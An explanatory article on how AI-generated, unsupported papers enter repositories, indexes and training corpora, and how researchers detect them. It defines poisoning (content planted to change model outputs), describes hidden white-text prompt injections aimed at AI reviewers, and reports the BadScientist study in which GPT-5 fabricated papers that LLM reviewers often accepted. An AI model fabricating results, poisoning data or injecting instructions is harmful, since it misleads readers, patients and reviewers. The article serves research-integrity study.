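# AI-generated papers in permanent archives and the contamination of later AI models

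## How papers enter the scholarly record and how language models use it

The scholarly record is the body of papers, datasets and descriptions of them that researchers cite and search services list. It now includes AI-generated papers, which look scholarly but whose text, and possibly findings, came mainly from a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Language models also search the record to answer questions, and developers train new models on its text. The worry is contamination, meaning unsupported or fabricated material that sits unmarked in an index or a collection of training text.

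Most of the formal checking in scholarship happens during peer review. A journal editor or conference committee sends a manuscript to other specialists, who look for faults and advise whether to publish it. Referees rarely rerun experiments. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) calls comparing every reference with outside records "an effort that scales poorly", and it would add to an already slow review. A preprint is a manuscript that its authors make public before peer review, or without ever seeking it. Preprints usually go to a repository, a service that stores research outputs and keeps them available.

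### From deposit to citation

Someone could, for example, ask a language model for a paper reporting that a herbal extract prevents migraine, with results from a clinical trial that nobody ran, and upload the file to Zenodo. Zenodo is a repository that grew out of a partnership between the physics laboratory CERN and the European project OpenAIRE in 2013. It takes work from every discipline and, according to *About Zenodo*, imposes no requirements on format, size or licence. The paper becomes public once the uploader fills in a form and presses a button.

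No expert has read it at that point. According to *What content is not suitable for Zenodo?*, Zenodo "does not assess the scientific correctness or quality of submissions" and leaves that work to reviewers and expert communities. The migraine paper breaks the repository's rules, which exclude fabricated findings and largely AI-generated content with no human research behind it. Zenodo trains software to detect spam, according to its *AI Usage Notice v1.0*. *What is your usage policy for generative AI for depositors?* expects depositors to disclose substantive use of AI, though failure to disclose is not by itself a reason for removal. Because Zenodo publishes submissions immediately, people can only apply these rules afterwards.

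arXiv, the main preprint repository for physics, mathematics and computer science, puts more in the way. First-time contributors need an endorsement from an established author, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported, and volunteer moderators look at submissions before they appear. They look quickly. A typical day, according to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*, may mean ten papers in about ten minutes, and the moderators are not referees. The computer science section has gone further with review articles and position papers: after a flood of them, many AI-generated, it began to require proof that a journal or conference had already accepted the paper, The Decoder reported. The research institute Data & Society sees a limit to this kind of tightening. Fluent machine text forces moderators to judge the argument instead of the surface, and arXiv was never the venue for such judgements.

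Zenodo registers a DOI for the migraine paper within seconds of publication. A DOI (digital object identifier) is a permanent string of characters that leads to a web page about a document or dataset. Repositories mostly register theirs with an agency called DataCite, and journal publishers mostly use another, Crossref. DataCite's *Best Practices for DOI Registration* requires the organisation that assigns a DOI to be responsible for the content, keep a public page for it and leave its metadata (the structured description of the item) open to all. Registration requires little information. The mandatory items in *DOI Minting and Resolution*, a guide from Australia's research data service, ARDC, include a web address, a title, the creators and a publisher. None of these requirements concerns whether the trial took place.

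Crossref does light checks on applicants for membership but does not assess the papers its members register. According to Crossref's *ISR part two*, staff check whether an applicant meets the membership criteria, is barred by sanctions, has misrepresented itself, or has previously lost its membership. In the year to October 2022, Crossref admitted 2,322 new members and declined 39 applications, 34 of them in effect from one organisation it had already expelled. Its reasons for this approach are respectable. It wants small and new publishers to take part, and it does not consider itself competent to judge their work. It prefers to publish the metadata and let others identify bad actors.

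Many readers nevertheless take a DOI for a seal of approval. Ondis (2016) called this "a fundamental misunderstanding" in *Beyond the DOI to richer metadata*, a post on Crossref's blog. Crossref staff repeated the point in *Scholarly Metadata as Trust Signals* (2024), writing that a DOI shows that the item exists. A DOI also tends to outlast the item, since DataCite's *DOI Persistence* rules out deleting a registered DOI.

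Registration makes the paper easy for machines to find. Crossref's *Why metadata matters for research integrity* points out that anyone can download the DOI metadata of both agencies through open interfaces and public data files. The large indexes, which are searchable catalogues of scholarly works, do this. OpenAlex, a free index run by a non-profit, holds more than 320 million works and adds tens of thousands a day, according to its *Works Overview*. Its software also visits about 5,000 repository addresses daily and collects whatever is new. The software then tries to match each record to a work already in the catalogue, by DOI or by title and author, and adds a new work if it finds no match, according to OpenAlex's *Repositories*. The migraine paper matches nothing, so it could be in the catalogue as a new work within days.

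As a matter of policy, OpenAlex sets no quality bar for the journals and repositories it covers, reasoning that users can filter out poor material but cannot restore what an index never included. Selective indexes have too often excluded good work because of its language or the part of the world it came from. Users who want vetted sources can apply a filter, such as a list of about 36,000 "core" sources out of some 255,000. Whoever runs the search has to apply the filter, and a program searching on a person's behalf might not do so.

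Many people and programs also rely on two other indexes, Semantic Scholar and Google Scholar. Semantic Scholar, from the Allen Institute for AI, draws on more than 50 sources, including Crossref, arXiv and its own web crawler. Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues (2023), in *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*, counted 205 million papers and 2.4 billion citation links in it. Google Scholar can list a paper that has no DOI and is not in a repository. According to its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters*, an author can put a PDF on a personal website with the title in large type, the names below it and a section headed "References" at the end, and the crawler should normally list it within several weeks. Updates to a paper already listed usually take six to nine months, so a correction can appear long after the error.

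In the last step, another author finds the migraine paper and cites it. Software at the indexes extracts the citing paper's reference list and matches the entries to known works, first by DOI and otherwise by details such as the title, as OpenAlex's *Citations* explains. Each match adds a link to the citation graph (the network of papers and the references between them) and adds one to the cited paper's citation count. Semantic Scholar also sorts citations by purpose (background, use of a method, comparison of results). None of these steps checks whether the cited paper supports the sentence that cites it. However, OpenAlex drops references to works it does not know, so a citation of a nonexistent paper will often leave no link in its graph.

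When a published article proves unreliable, the journal can retract it by publishing a notice that readers should no longer rely on it. The journal usually leaves the text online, marked as retracted. An editorial in JCOM, a journal of science communication, recalls a 2025 case in which Moore found that most of the references in a published article were fabricated, and the article was retracted. Indexes then have to record the retraction, and they can get this wrong. Portenoy (2024), in *Retractions data update*, told OpenAlex users that the catalogue had labelled about 2,300 works as retracted when they had received only corrections or expressions of concern. Hauschke and Nazarovets (2025), in *(Non-)retracted academic papers in OpenAlex*, found that the error arose when accurate Crossref data was reduced to a single yes-or-no field. The migraine paper has no journal or editor to retract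 it, so only its uploader or Zenodo can withdraw it.

### Two ways a language model meets the paper

A model can receive the paper through retrieval when someone asks about migraine. Software turns the question into a search, picks the highest-ranking documents and adds passages from them to the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them. The model itself does not change. The research assistant Elicit searches more than 126 million papers from the Semantic Scholar corpus, and its quick search returns up to eight relevant papers with a summary in seconds. The migraine paper can affect an answer only if it is in the index and ranks among the few documents selected.

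Papers also reach language models through training. A training corpus is the collection of text from which a model learns. The developer copies the text, filters it and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software then adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, until the model predicts text well. After training, the model uses these weights without access to the documents.

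*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which presents an open training corpus, reports that nearly all large-scale training datasets include scholarly text. This text can come directly from the scholarly indexes. For *Common Corpus*, which contains about two trillion tokens of openly licensed text, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) built much of the scientific part from OpenAlex, keeping works under three permissive types of licence. The migraine paper would meet that condition if its uploader chose one of these licences.

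Developers filter papers, mostly for form. One of the scientific collections in the Common Pile leaves out papers that are too short, have incorrect metadata, are not in English or contain scanning errors. *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training* (2026) describes a more elaborate pipeline, used to train existing models further on arXiv papers. A small model removed clearly defective papers, leaving 1.8 million. For a second training set, the project applied stricter limits on length, language and repeated paragraphs, then used a stronger model to score the remaining papers and kept 356,000. A model that scores papers might notice an implausible trial, but tests of form are least able to catch fabrications that are fluent and well formatted.

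The clearest difference between the two routes is speed. Retrieval can find a paper as soon as the index lists it, which takes days or weeks. Training takes longer because developers must first copy the literature as it stands on some date, then train the model on that copy. The arXiv project used papers up to January 2026 and appeared in August. *SciTBERT* (2026), a family of models for scientific text, was trained on a Semantic Scholar copy of 13 March 2026 and appeared in October. The lag was about seven months in both cases, though it may be longer or shorter for a large commercial model. In principle, a model's training data contains no papers released after the copy was made. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) relied on this cutoff to test models on papers that should not have been in their training data, but a manual audit of 200 of those papers found that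 0.5% had earlier public versions.

Search and training also differ in what removing a paper achieves. If Zenodo withdraws the migraine paper and the index refreshes its entry, the next search no longer returns it, and the model can answer without it. But deleting the paper from the archive doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on it, or remove it from copies of the corpus that other developers have downloaded. Developers would have to drop the paper and train again, or try to suppress the claim in the finished model.

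A retrieval system can show its sources, so a careful reader of the migraine answer could open the link and notice a lone deposit with no journal behind it. A claim drawn from the model's weights has no source attached. Provenance, the documented origin of a text, can be lost even before training starts. *SciTBERT*, for example, used only the body text of its full papers. Many current assistants combine retrieval and trained knowledge in one answer, so a user cannot always tell which sentence came from where. Repositories, in turn, cannot easily tell whether automated traffic serves live questions or training. In *Zenodo performance*, Guglielmetto-Chaleard and Hinge (2026) blamed a slowdown of the service partly on crawlers and AI-related systems, but did not establish how much of that traffic served each purpose.

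### The argument in six premises

A simpler version of this worry predates chatbots. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) describes cases that Dalby documented in 2009, in which news media repeated fabricated statements from Wikipedia, and Wikipedia later cited the media as verified sources. The essay predicts a similar problem with AI, in which machine-written articles that Wikipedia accepts would "inevitably" end up in training data and contaminate it. "Inevitably" is a strong claim, and for scholarly papers the argument needs six premises.

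1. Unsupported AI-generated papers enter archives in number. This would be false if such papers were rare, or if most papers written with AI reported sound work.
2. They stay there, and indexes list them. Fast removal by repositories, or filtering by indexes, would defeat this one.
3. The citation graph absorbs them, or absorbs references like them. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) suggests that AI-generated surveys may gain citations simply because they are easy to find. That is a conjecture, and the papers might equally sit unread.
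4. Models retrieve them and repeat what they claim. The ranking may bury them, or the model may treat a weak source with suspicion.
5. Models trained on them learn their claims. Filters may remove the papers first, and a claim that occurs once among trillions of tokens may leave no usable trace.
6. People, or later models, then take the repetition for independent support. The name for this is apparent validation: copies of one source count as several. It does not arise where readers trace the copies back.

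Each premise can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own evidence. A count of machine-written papers on arXiv is evidence about the first premise but not the fifth. The six premises don't all have to hold, because retrieval and training are separate routes, and either could deliver a false claim to a user if the other were closed. A paper that nobody has cited can still come up in a search. The words "in number" matter less for topics that almost nobody has written about, where one or two documents can fill the first page of results.

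## When an AI-generated paper counts as contamination

The first premise is about unsupported papers, so a count of machine-written papers can't show whether it is true. An unsupported claim contaminates an index or a training corpus if it is included unmarked, even if nobody meant to mislead.

A claim has support when the evidence or argument it needs exists and someone could in principle check it. For example, the trial took place, the proof holds, or the cited work contains the result. A claim can be true without support. The herbal extract might prevent migraine, but the migraine paper would still contaminate an index because nobody ran the trial. An accurate report of an honest trial is not contamination, even if the trial's result is misleading by chance. Contamination is judged claim by claim, so one invented table contaminates the index even if the rest of the literature review is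 careful.

Discussions of machine-written science tend to run together who or what wrote the text, whether its claims have support, and whether the paper discloses its origin. These combine as follows:

| Who wrote the text | Do the claims have support? | What the paper discloses | Contamination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | Yes | Use of AI | No |
| A model | Yes | Nothing | No, though it may break a venue's rules |
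| A model | No | Only that a model wrote the text | Yes |
| A model | No | That the findings are invented or untested | No, while the label stays attached |
| A person | Yes | Nothing | No |
| A person | No | Nothing | Yes |

Whether a paper counts as contamination never depends on whether a model or a person wrote it. Disclosure matters only when it is about the paper's claims. For example, a note saying that a model drafted the text of the migraine paper would still leave readers believing the trial took place.

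By this definition, people were contaminating the literature with invented data and proofs with gaps long before language models existed. Doing so now costs less. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, put the cost of one automated system at roughly $15 a paper and describe another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

Poisoning is contamination that someone places on purpose to change a model's output or behaviour. The migraine paper is poisoning if a company that sells the extract uploaded it so that chatbots would recommend the product, but only contamination if the uploader just wanted a longer publication list. The chatbot's answer misleads a patient either way. The motive matters for defence because a poisoner will study whatever filter is in use and write papers that get past it, while someone padding a CV probably won't bother.

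### Hard cases

Suppose an AI system finds a theorem and the proof is checked by a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by formal rules. Few claims have better support, although somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem as the paper words it. The paper can still break a norm in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations informed by more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It holds that authors should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Software can verify the argument for them, but they still have to understand it. A theorem that nobody understands may be bad for mathematics, but a model that repeats it is repeating a proved result.

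A long AI-written proof that no person or program has checked is harder to classify. The paper counts as contamination if the proof has a gap, but not if the argument holds, because a valid proof supports its own result. Nobody knows which is the case until someone checks the proof, so an index can contain contamination that no one can yet identify.

A correct paper that a model has polished does not count as contamination if the polishing left its claims unchanged. Changing "may reduce" to "reduces", however, makes a claim stronger, and the data may not support the stronger claim.

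A speculative essay can become contamination even if its author labels it honestly. If the word "speculative" appears only in the deposit's description field, the label is lost when an index copies just the title and abstract, or when a developer keeps only the body text, as SciTBERT's developers did with their full papers. The deposit is still labeled, but the index or corpus now contains an unsupported claim with no warning. A warning would be more likely to survive in the sentences that make the claim.

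Formulaic papers are harder to classify. Many take a public health dataset, pick one habit and one disease, and report that the two are correlated. If the correlation is real and the paper claims nothing more, it wastes readers' time but contaminates nothing. But a paper mill, a business that produces and sells fabricated or formulaic papers, might test 1,000 pairs of variables that have no real relationship. About 50 pairs would pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance. If the mill wrote up those 50 and never mentioned the other 950, every calculation in the papers could be correct, but readers would conclude that the relationships hold outside the dataset. That claim would have almost no support, because the mill left out the evidence against it.

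Torres (2026), in *No. 028*, an issue of a newsletter on AI and science, relays a warning that future paper mills in mathematics will produce valid proofs instead of fakes. Such papers might be worthless, but they would be true. They would not contaminate anything, though they could bury better work. arXiv has responded to the growing volume of submissions with a cap that applies to sound and unsound papers alike. Since October 2026 it has allowed each submitter two papers a month, after monthly submissions grew from roughly 9,900 in September 2016 to roughly 40,400 in September 2026. It still received 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

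An AI-written survey that cites real references and adds nothing new isn't contamination either, as long as each sentence reports its source correctly. A sentence that misreports its source is contamination, even if the reference is real. Archives disagree about whether to host such surveys. The Decoder reported that arXiv never officially accepted review articles, though moderators let them in at their discretion until the flood of them in 2025. The newer archive AiraXiv explicitly encourages AI-generated surveys. An accurate survey can still cause harm later if a reader or a model counts it as another source for findings it only repeats.

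### AI authorship in mathematics

AI involvement can't be the test for contamination, because correct theorems would then count as contamination along with faulty ones, even if a proof assistant had checked every step of the correct proofs.

Mathematicians also disagree about whose name belongs on such work. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) describes the technical paper on Erdős's unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The technical paper lists "OpenAI" as its only author, although OpenAI researchers prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, defended this by saying that the whole company had achieved the result.

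Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, extends the argument to systems that do research on their own. He argues that scientists who use these systems must oversee them, disclose what the systems contributed and answer questions about the results.

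Thousands of mathematicians have signed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorses and which affirms "the humanity of authorship". Others declined to sign because they believe an AI system that generates a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* replies that the declaration's position is a political statement and doesn't follow from a universal concept of an author. This seems right, and it explains why the byline doesn't help find contamination, since mathematicians who agree that a proof is correct can still disagree about who should sign it.

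Disclosure is more useful than the byline because it can tell a reader where to look for errors. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements, and he opens his own essay with one. It names the model, lists what he used it for, including checking facts and helping with the bibliography, and says he wrote all the text himself. A reader then knows to check the facts and references.

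GenRxiv, a preprint archive for research that AI has substantially generated, takes nearly the opposite approach and doesn't ask authors to say what the AI did. Authors must be people, and they must confirm that they have reviewed the work and checked its accuracy. This confirmation bears more directly on whether a paper's claims are supported than a disclosure does, though it depends on the author's word. arXiv penalizes visible signs that nobody checked the work. According to CERN Courier, it suspends authors on "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist, or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers from an experiment.

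### Archives for AI-written papers

Several archives aim to judge papers on quality, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote them. The most elaborate is aiXiv, which *Scaling Laws in Scientific Discovery with AI and Robot Scientists* proposed in March 2025 and Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later designed in detail in *aiXiv*. It takes research proposals and finished papers from people or AI agents. Software first checks each submission for prompt injection, which means hidden instructions (in white text, for example) that tell an AI reviewer to be generous. Five language-model reviewers then assess the submission, using a search of Semantic Scholar. The author can revise and resubmit, and aiXiv publishes the work if at least three of the five vote to accept. It also assigns a DOI, so indexes can include an accepted paper in the same way as any other. In August 2025, aiXiv was a development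 version with a waiting list.

AiraXiv gives its AI reviewers less power. Software screens submissions and can reject them for harmful or manipulative content, but the AI reviews serve only as advice to authors and readers and do not decide what appears (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *AiraXiv*). The archive also hosted submissions for a 2025 conference on AI scientists, where a human expert made each final decision. AI systems had generated 82 of the 114 submissions, and people had written the other 32. The conference accepted 31.7% of the AI-generated papers and half of the human-written ones.

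Two other archives require much less. ai.viXra opened in March 2025 as an offshoot of viXra, which sets no threshold for quality. The offshoot keeps AI-assisted papers separate from viXra's other papers and screens them only lightly. clawXiv is for AI agents, which register through an API with a name and a short bio.

AgentRxiv, which Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor described in 2025, is a framework for research groups made up of AI agents. The agents upload reports to a shared server, and other agents retrieve them as starting points for new work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger 2026 experiment that Schmidgall helped lead, in which 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server for twelve weeks and wrote 936 studies. An error in an early report could spread quickly in such a system, though a later agent could also catch it.

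The dedicated archives are small. viXra, which dates from 2009, holds about 39,000 records, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *ViXra*. arXiv received more than that in October 2026 alone. General repositories and journals are therefore likely to matter more for the scholarly record as a whole, whatever the dedicated archives let through.

The archives' founders make a serious case for them. Zhang and colleagues argue that sound AI-generated research has few places to be published, because journals can't review papers as fast as machines now write them and most venues forbid AI authorship. The bans also discourage people from admitting what AI did, so an archive that welcomes such work removes one reason to hide its origin. Pan and colleagues add that AiraXiv makes room for negative results and replication attempts, which can save others from repeating failed work. They also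 suggest that human moderation and outside peer review may no longer be strictly necessary, but that depends on whether AI reviewers can recognise an unsupported paper.

### Whether AI reviewers can judge support

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *BadScientist* by having OpenAI's GPT-5 write papers on AI research without running any experiments, inventing whatever results it needed. It used five tactics, separately and together: claiming spectacular gains, choosing flattering comparisons, adding precise-looking statistics, polishing the presentation and hiding a gap in a proof. Three other OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the papers. To set a realistic pass mark, the researchers ran the same reviewers on 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and picked the score that best reproduced the conference's acceptance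 rate of about 32%.

At that mark the reviewers accepted between 32% and 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on the tactic, so these papers did at least as well as real submissions. Claiming spectacular gains worked best, and with a slightly lower pass mark 82% of the papers using that tactic were accepted.

Depending on the tactic, at least one of the three reviewers raised a concern about integrity in 31% to 52% of the papers. They often accepted the paper anyway. For example, o4-mini gave a passing score to at least half of the papers it had flagged. Jiang and colleagues then explicitly instructed the reviewers to look for fabrication and tested them on 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. The share of papers with a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the share accepted also rose, from 28% to 44%. When o3's only task was detection, it caught 98% of the fabricated papers but wrongly flagged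 84% of the real ones.

This matters for aiXiv's rule that three of five reviewers must pass a paper. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of passing an unsound paper, the chance that three or more pass it is about 16% when their mistakes are independent, but 30% when the same tricks fool all of them at once. Jiang and colleagues prove that the random error in a panel's verdict shrinks exponentially as reviewers are added, but they assume independence and measure error against the reviewers' own average opinion. If that average is wrong, adding reviewers makes the panel more consistently wrong.

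The experiment is limited because no humans took part and its reviewers are 2025 models. Newer models may do better, although a survey by Kong and colleagues that runs to June 2026 still found leading models fabricating results and missing hidden errors. At the AiraXiv conference, where humans decided which papers to accept, AI scores gave some indication of the decisions, since an accepted paper had a 78% chance of outscoring a rejected one.

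More importantly, the reviewers in *BadScientist* saw only the text and could not run anything. Maier's account of the 936 agents suggests that this matters a lot, since he found that agents checked work reliably when they ran the code. The agents also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them, and in the first laboratory 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. But most of their experiments used language models small enough for another agent to rerun the work. The migraine paper has nothing to rerun, so a reviewer, human or machine, would have to ask for the trial's registration and patient records. Neither aiXiv's panel nor AiraXiv's reviewers look beyond the submission and the published literature.

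## How machine-made papers are detected and counted

Testing the first premise requires counting papers that are both AI-generated and unsupported, but current methods mostly count one or the other. Asking authors doesn't work well, because many don't disclose their use of AI even where journals require it. Physics World's *Scientists are failing to disclose their use of AI despite journal mandates* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 5.2 million papers that found a big gap between use and disclosure. Investigators therefore look for traces, such as wording that software leaves behind, resemblance to known fakes, or a jump in the number of papers on one dataset.

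### Nonsense generators and tortured phrases

The oldest traces of machine writing come from programs far simpler than a language model. SCIgen, which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote as a spoof about 20 years ago, fills fixed sentence patterns with computer science jargon. Anyone who knows the patterns can search for them, and a reader can see that the papers make no sense. These papers are also rare. Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov (2021), in *Tortured phrases*, cite an estimate of 4.29 per million papers.

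Cabanac and his co-authors looked for a more common kind of text, which is copied and then run through a paraphrasing tool so that plagiarism software no longer recognises it. The cruder tools replace words with synonyms one at a time, even within technical terms, so "artificial intelligence" becomes "counterfeit consciousness" and "signal to noise" becomes "flag to clamor". No specialist would write these "tortured phrases", so they are good evidence that a tool did.

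In May 2021 Cabanac and colleagues searched Dimensions, a large scholarly index, for 30 such phrases. Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems* had the most matches of any journal. Its median time from submission to acceptance had fallen from 161 days in its 2018–2020 volumes to 25 days in those of early 2021, which suggests that its reviewing was also a problem.

Cabanac built the Problematic Paper Screener to run such searches automatically. It goes through 130 million papers every week, according to *Problematic Paper Screener* (2025), an article in The Conversation by two of the screener's developers. By then it had found nearly 19,000 papers with at least five tortured phrases each and more than 280 SCIgen papers, according to Brewminate's reprint of the article.

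The number of papers the screener finds depends heavily on the threshold its developers set. A single match can be ambiguous, since "enormous information" may be a mangled "big data" or just an ordinary description. IRIT's *‘Tortured Phrases’ Detector*, the public list at the Toulouse institute where Cabanac works, therefore shows only papers with five or more tortured phrases, or with at least one obvious one, which make up 3% of all papers with any match. An earlier rule required two phrases, and CNRS News reported that at least 98% of the papers it caught were plagiarized. That rule caught 416 papers from 2018 and more than 1,500 from 2021, when nearly 6 million articles were published.

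People still have to check the results. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"*, a 2025 paper on tortured phrases in visualization research, predicts that the screener will flag it because it quotes so many of them. *Screening Articles for Tortured Phrases With a Regular Expressions–Based Detector* (Clausse, Cabanac and colleagues, 2025) compared the screener with a new program that used the same list of more than 7,000 expressions. The two sets of flagged articles overlapped by only 58%. Of the first 200 agreements and disagreements the team analysed, 48 were false alarms and 52 were papers the new program had missed. Software can also propose new phrases for the list, but about four in ten suggestions from the best method in *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) were wrong (precision 0.61).

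A more serious weakness is that the screener detects the output of an older kind of tool, which chatbots have overtaken. A current language model can reword a stolen paragraph about artificial intelligence without changing the term itself, so a paper mill that switched tools would disappear from the list even if it kept selling plagiarized papers. Publishers are still dealing with papers made with the older tools. In October 2026, IOP Publishing retracted nearly 100 conference papers over tortured phrases such as "savvy lattices" and "shrewd homes", according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026).

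### Leftover chatbot sentences

People who paste a chatbot's answer into a manuscript sometimes include its remarks about itself. Haider, Söderström and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-fabricated scientific papers on Google Scholar*, searched Google Scholar for two phrases typical of ChatGPT at the time: "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data". They found 227 papers.

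The researchers then read the papers together and judged how the text was used in each one. They set aside 88, or 39% of the hits, because the authors had declared their use of the chatbot or had a legitimate reason for it. Even a phrase this specific therefore needs a human check. The other 139 papers were presented as ordinary research, with no acknowledgement of the chatbot.

| Where the paper appeared | Computing | Environment | Health | Other subjects | Total |
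|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals in the main citation databases | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| Other journals | 18 | 18 | 13 | 40 | 89 |
| University databases (student papers) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| Working papers, mostly preprints | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Total | 32 | 27 | 20 | 60 | 139 |

Most of the papers Haider and colleagues found were in journals that the main citation databases don't index, but 19 were in indexed journals. Computing, environment and health together accounted for 57% of the papers. Haider and colleagues stress these subjects because they are relevant to policy, and someone might want to manipulate the evidence used to make it.

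The team also searched the web for the exact titles of the health and environment papers. The 20 health papers turned up at 46 addresses and the 27 environment papers at 56, not counting the original publication. ResearchGate, a social network for academics, hosted the most copies. Others were on the conference service EasyChair, the researcher registry ORCID and Twitter. A journal that retracts one of these papers has no control over the copies.

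Haider and colleagues sorted papers by whether chatbot use was undeclared or deceptive. They did not test the findings, so "fabricated" in the study's title does not mean the findings were shown to be false. After reading the 139 papers, they thought almost all probably contained generated text throughout, which makes careful research unlikely. Some of the papers' claims may still be true and even well supported. The team also describes its sample as small and easy to recognise as fraudulent.

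### Words that models favour

A careful author who deletes the chatbot's remarks may still keep its vocabulary. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found that "delve" became about 16 times as common in papers between 2022 and 2024, and "underscore" about 11 times. A jump of this size across a million papers shows that how people write has changed, but a single "delve" doesn't prove that an author used a chatbot, since people already used the word.

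Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, used jumps in word frequency to estimate how many biomedical abstracts language models had processed. They projected earlier trends in word use forward and compared them with actual use, much as researchers estimate excess deaths in a pandemic. They concluded that the share for 2024 was at least 13.5%.

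*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) shows why that figure was too low. In December 2025, for example, 50% of the abstracts in its collection contained the word "these", while the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicted 33%. The gap suggests that a model wrote or edited at least 17% of the abstracts, but it doesn't count model-edited abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway.

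Let β be the share of abstracts that a model wrote or edited. Let h be the share of purely human abstracts with the word, and m the share of model-edited abstracts with it. The observed share q is then a mixture:

q = (1 − β)h + βm, so β = (q − h) / (m − h)

Nobody can observe m directly, but it can't exceed 1. Setting it to 1 gives the smallest possible β, here 0.17 / 0.67, or about 25%. The researchers then replace the single word with a large set of words that models use unusually often, and count papers that contain any of them. Nearly every paper written or edited with a model will contain at least one, so m is close to 1 and the minimum is close to the true share.

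They applied this to 1.19 million papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The estimate for full papers was 52% in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025 alone. This is the newest large estimate and is far above earlier ones, but it depends on a trend line that ends in 2022. The method counts some papers written without any help from a model if people have picked up the models' vocabulary from reading it, and misses some papers if authors now delete the words known to be typical of models.

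Holzwarth and colleagues tested the method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points. However, the simulation gave the method the correct human word frequencies, so it couldn't test the trend line. Two other checks are more reassuring. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used language models for help with writing. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) applied a similar calculation to a set of control words and found almost no surplus, with 89,617 abstracts in 2024 against an expected 87,318. A general drift in academic vocabulary would probably have affected those words too. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) nevertheless describes its figure as a conditional lower bound, because it counts only abstracts whose wording departs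 from the old trend.

Even if the 89% figure is exactly right, it is weak evidence of contamination, because one AI-polished sentence can be enough for a paper to be counted. In excerpts of equal length, signs of AI appeared in 68% of discussion sections but only 32% of methods sections. They were also much more common in papers from South Korea (85% in 2025) than in those from the United Kingdom (28%). This pattern suggests that many researchers are using AI to help with their English, which is no reason to doubt their results.

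Another method is to generate sample text with a model, measure its word frequencies and estimate what mixture of human and machine text best matches the literature. *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to papers up to September 2024. The result depends on which model writes the samples and how the researchers prompt it. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, two teams that used this approach on computer science abstracts from early 2024 got estimates of 35% and 18%.

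### Detectors that judge passages

Counting words across a literature can't show which papers are machine-made, so researchers use classifiers, either their own or a company's, trained to tell human from machine text. *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature* (She, 2026) applied one called Pangram to papers from 13 well-known biomedical journals, leaving out the methods sections. Pangram correctly labelled all 1,000 papers in a sample from 2021 as human. The study then had models rewrite sections of ten old papers. Pangram caught every section by ChatGPT 5 and by two very recent models, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, but only seven of ten abstracts by the equally new ChatGPT 5.1. A detector can therefore miss text from a new model whose style differs from what the detector has learned.

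The estimates look contradictory when set side by side, mostly because they count different things.

| Study | Papers | What counts as AI use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | A surplus of favoured words | At least 13.5% |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer science papers, to September 2024 | Word frequencies that match a human–machine mixture | Up to 22% |
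| Holzwarth and colleagues | Biomedical papers, December 2025 | A surplus of favoured words anywhere in the paper | 89% |
| She | 13 biomedical journals, 2025 | At least one passage that reads as AI-written | 12.4% |
| She | The same journals | The whole text reads as AI-written | About 0.1% |

Pangram classifies text in windows of several hundred words, so it usually won't flag a paper in which a chatbot fixed a few sentences. The 13 journals include *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, where She found hardly any AI text.

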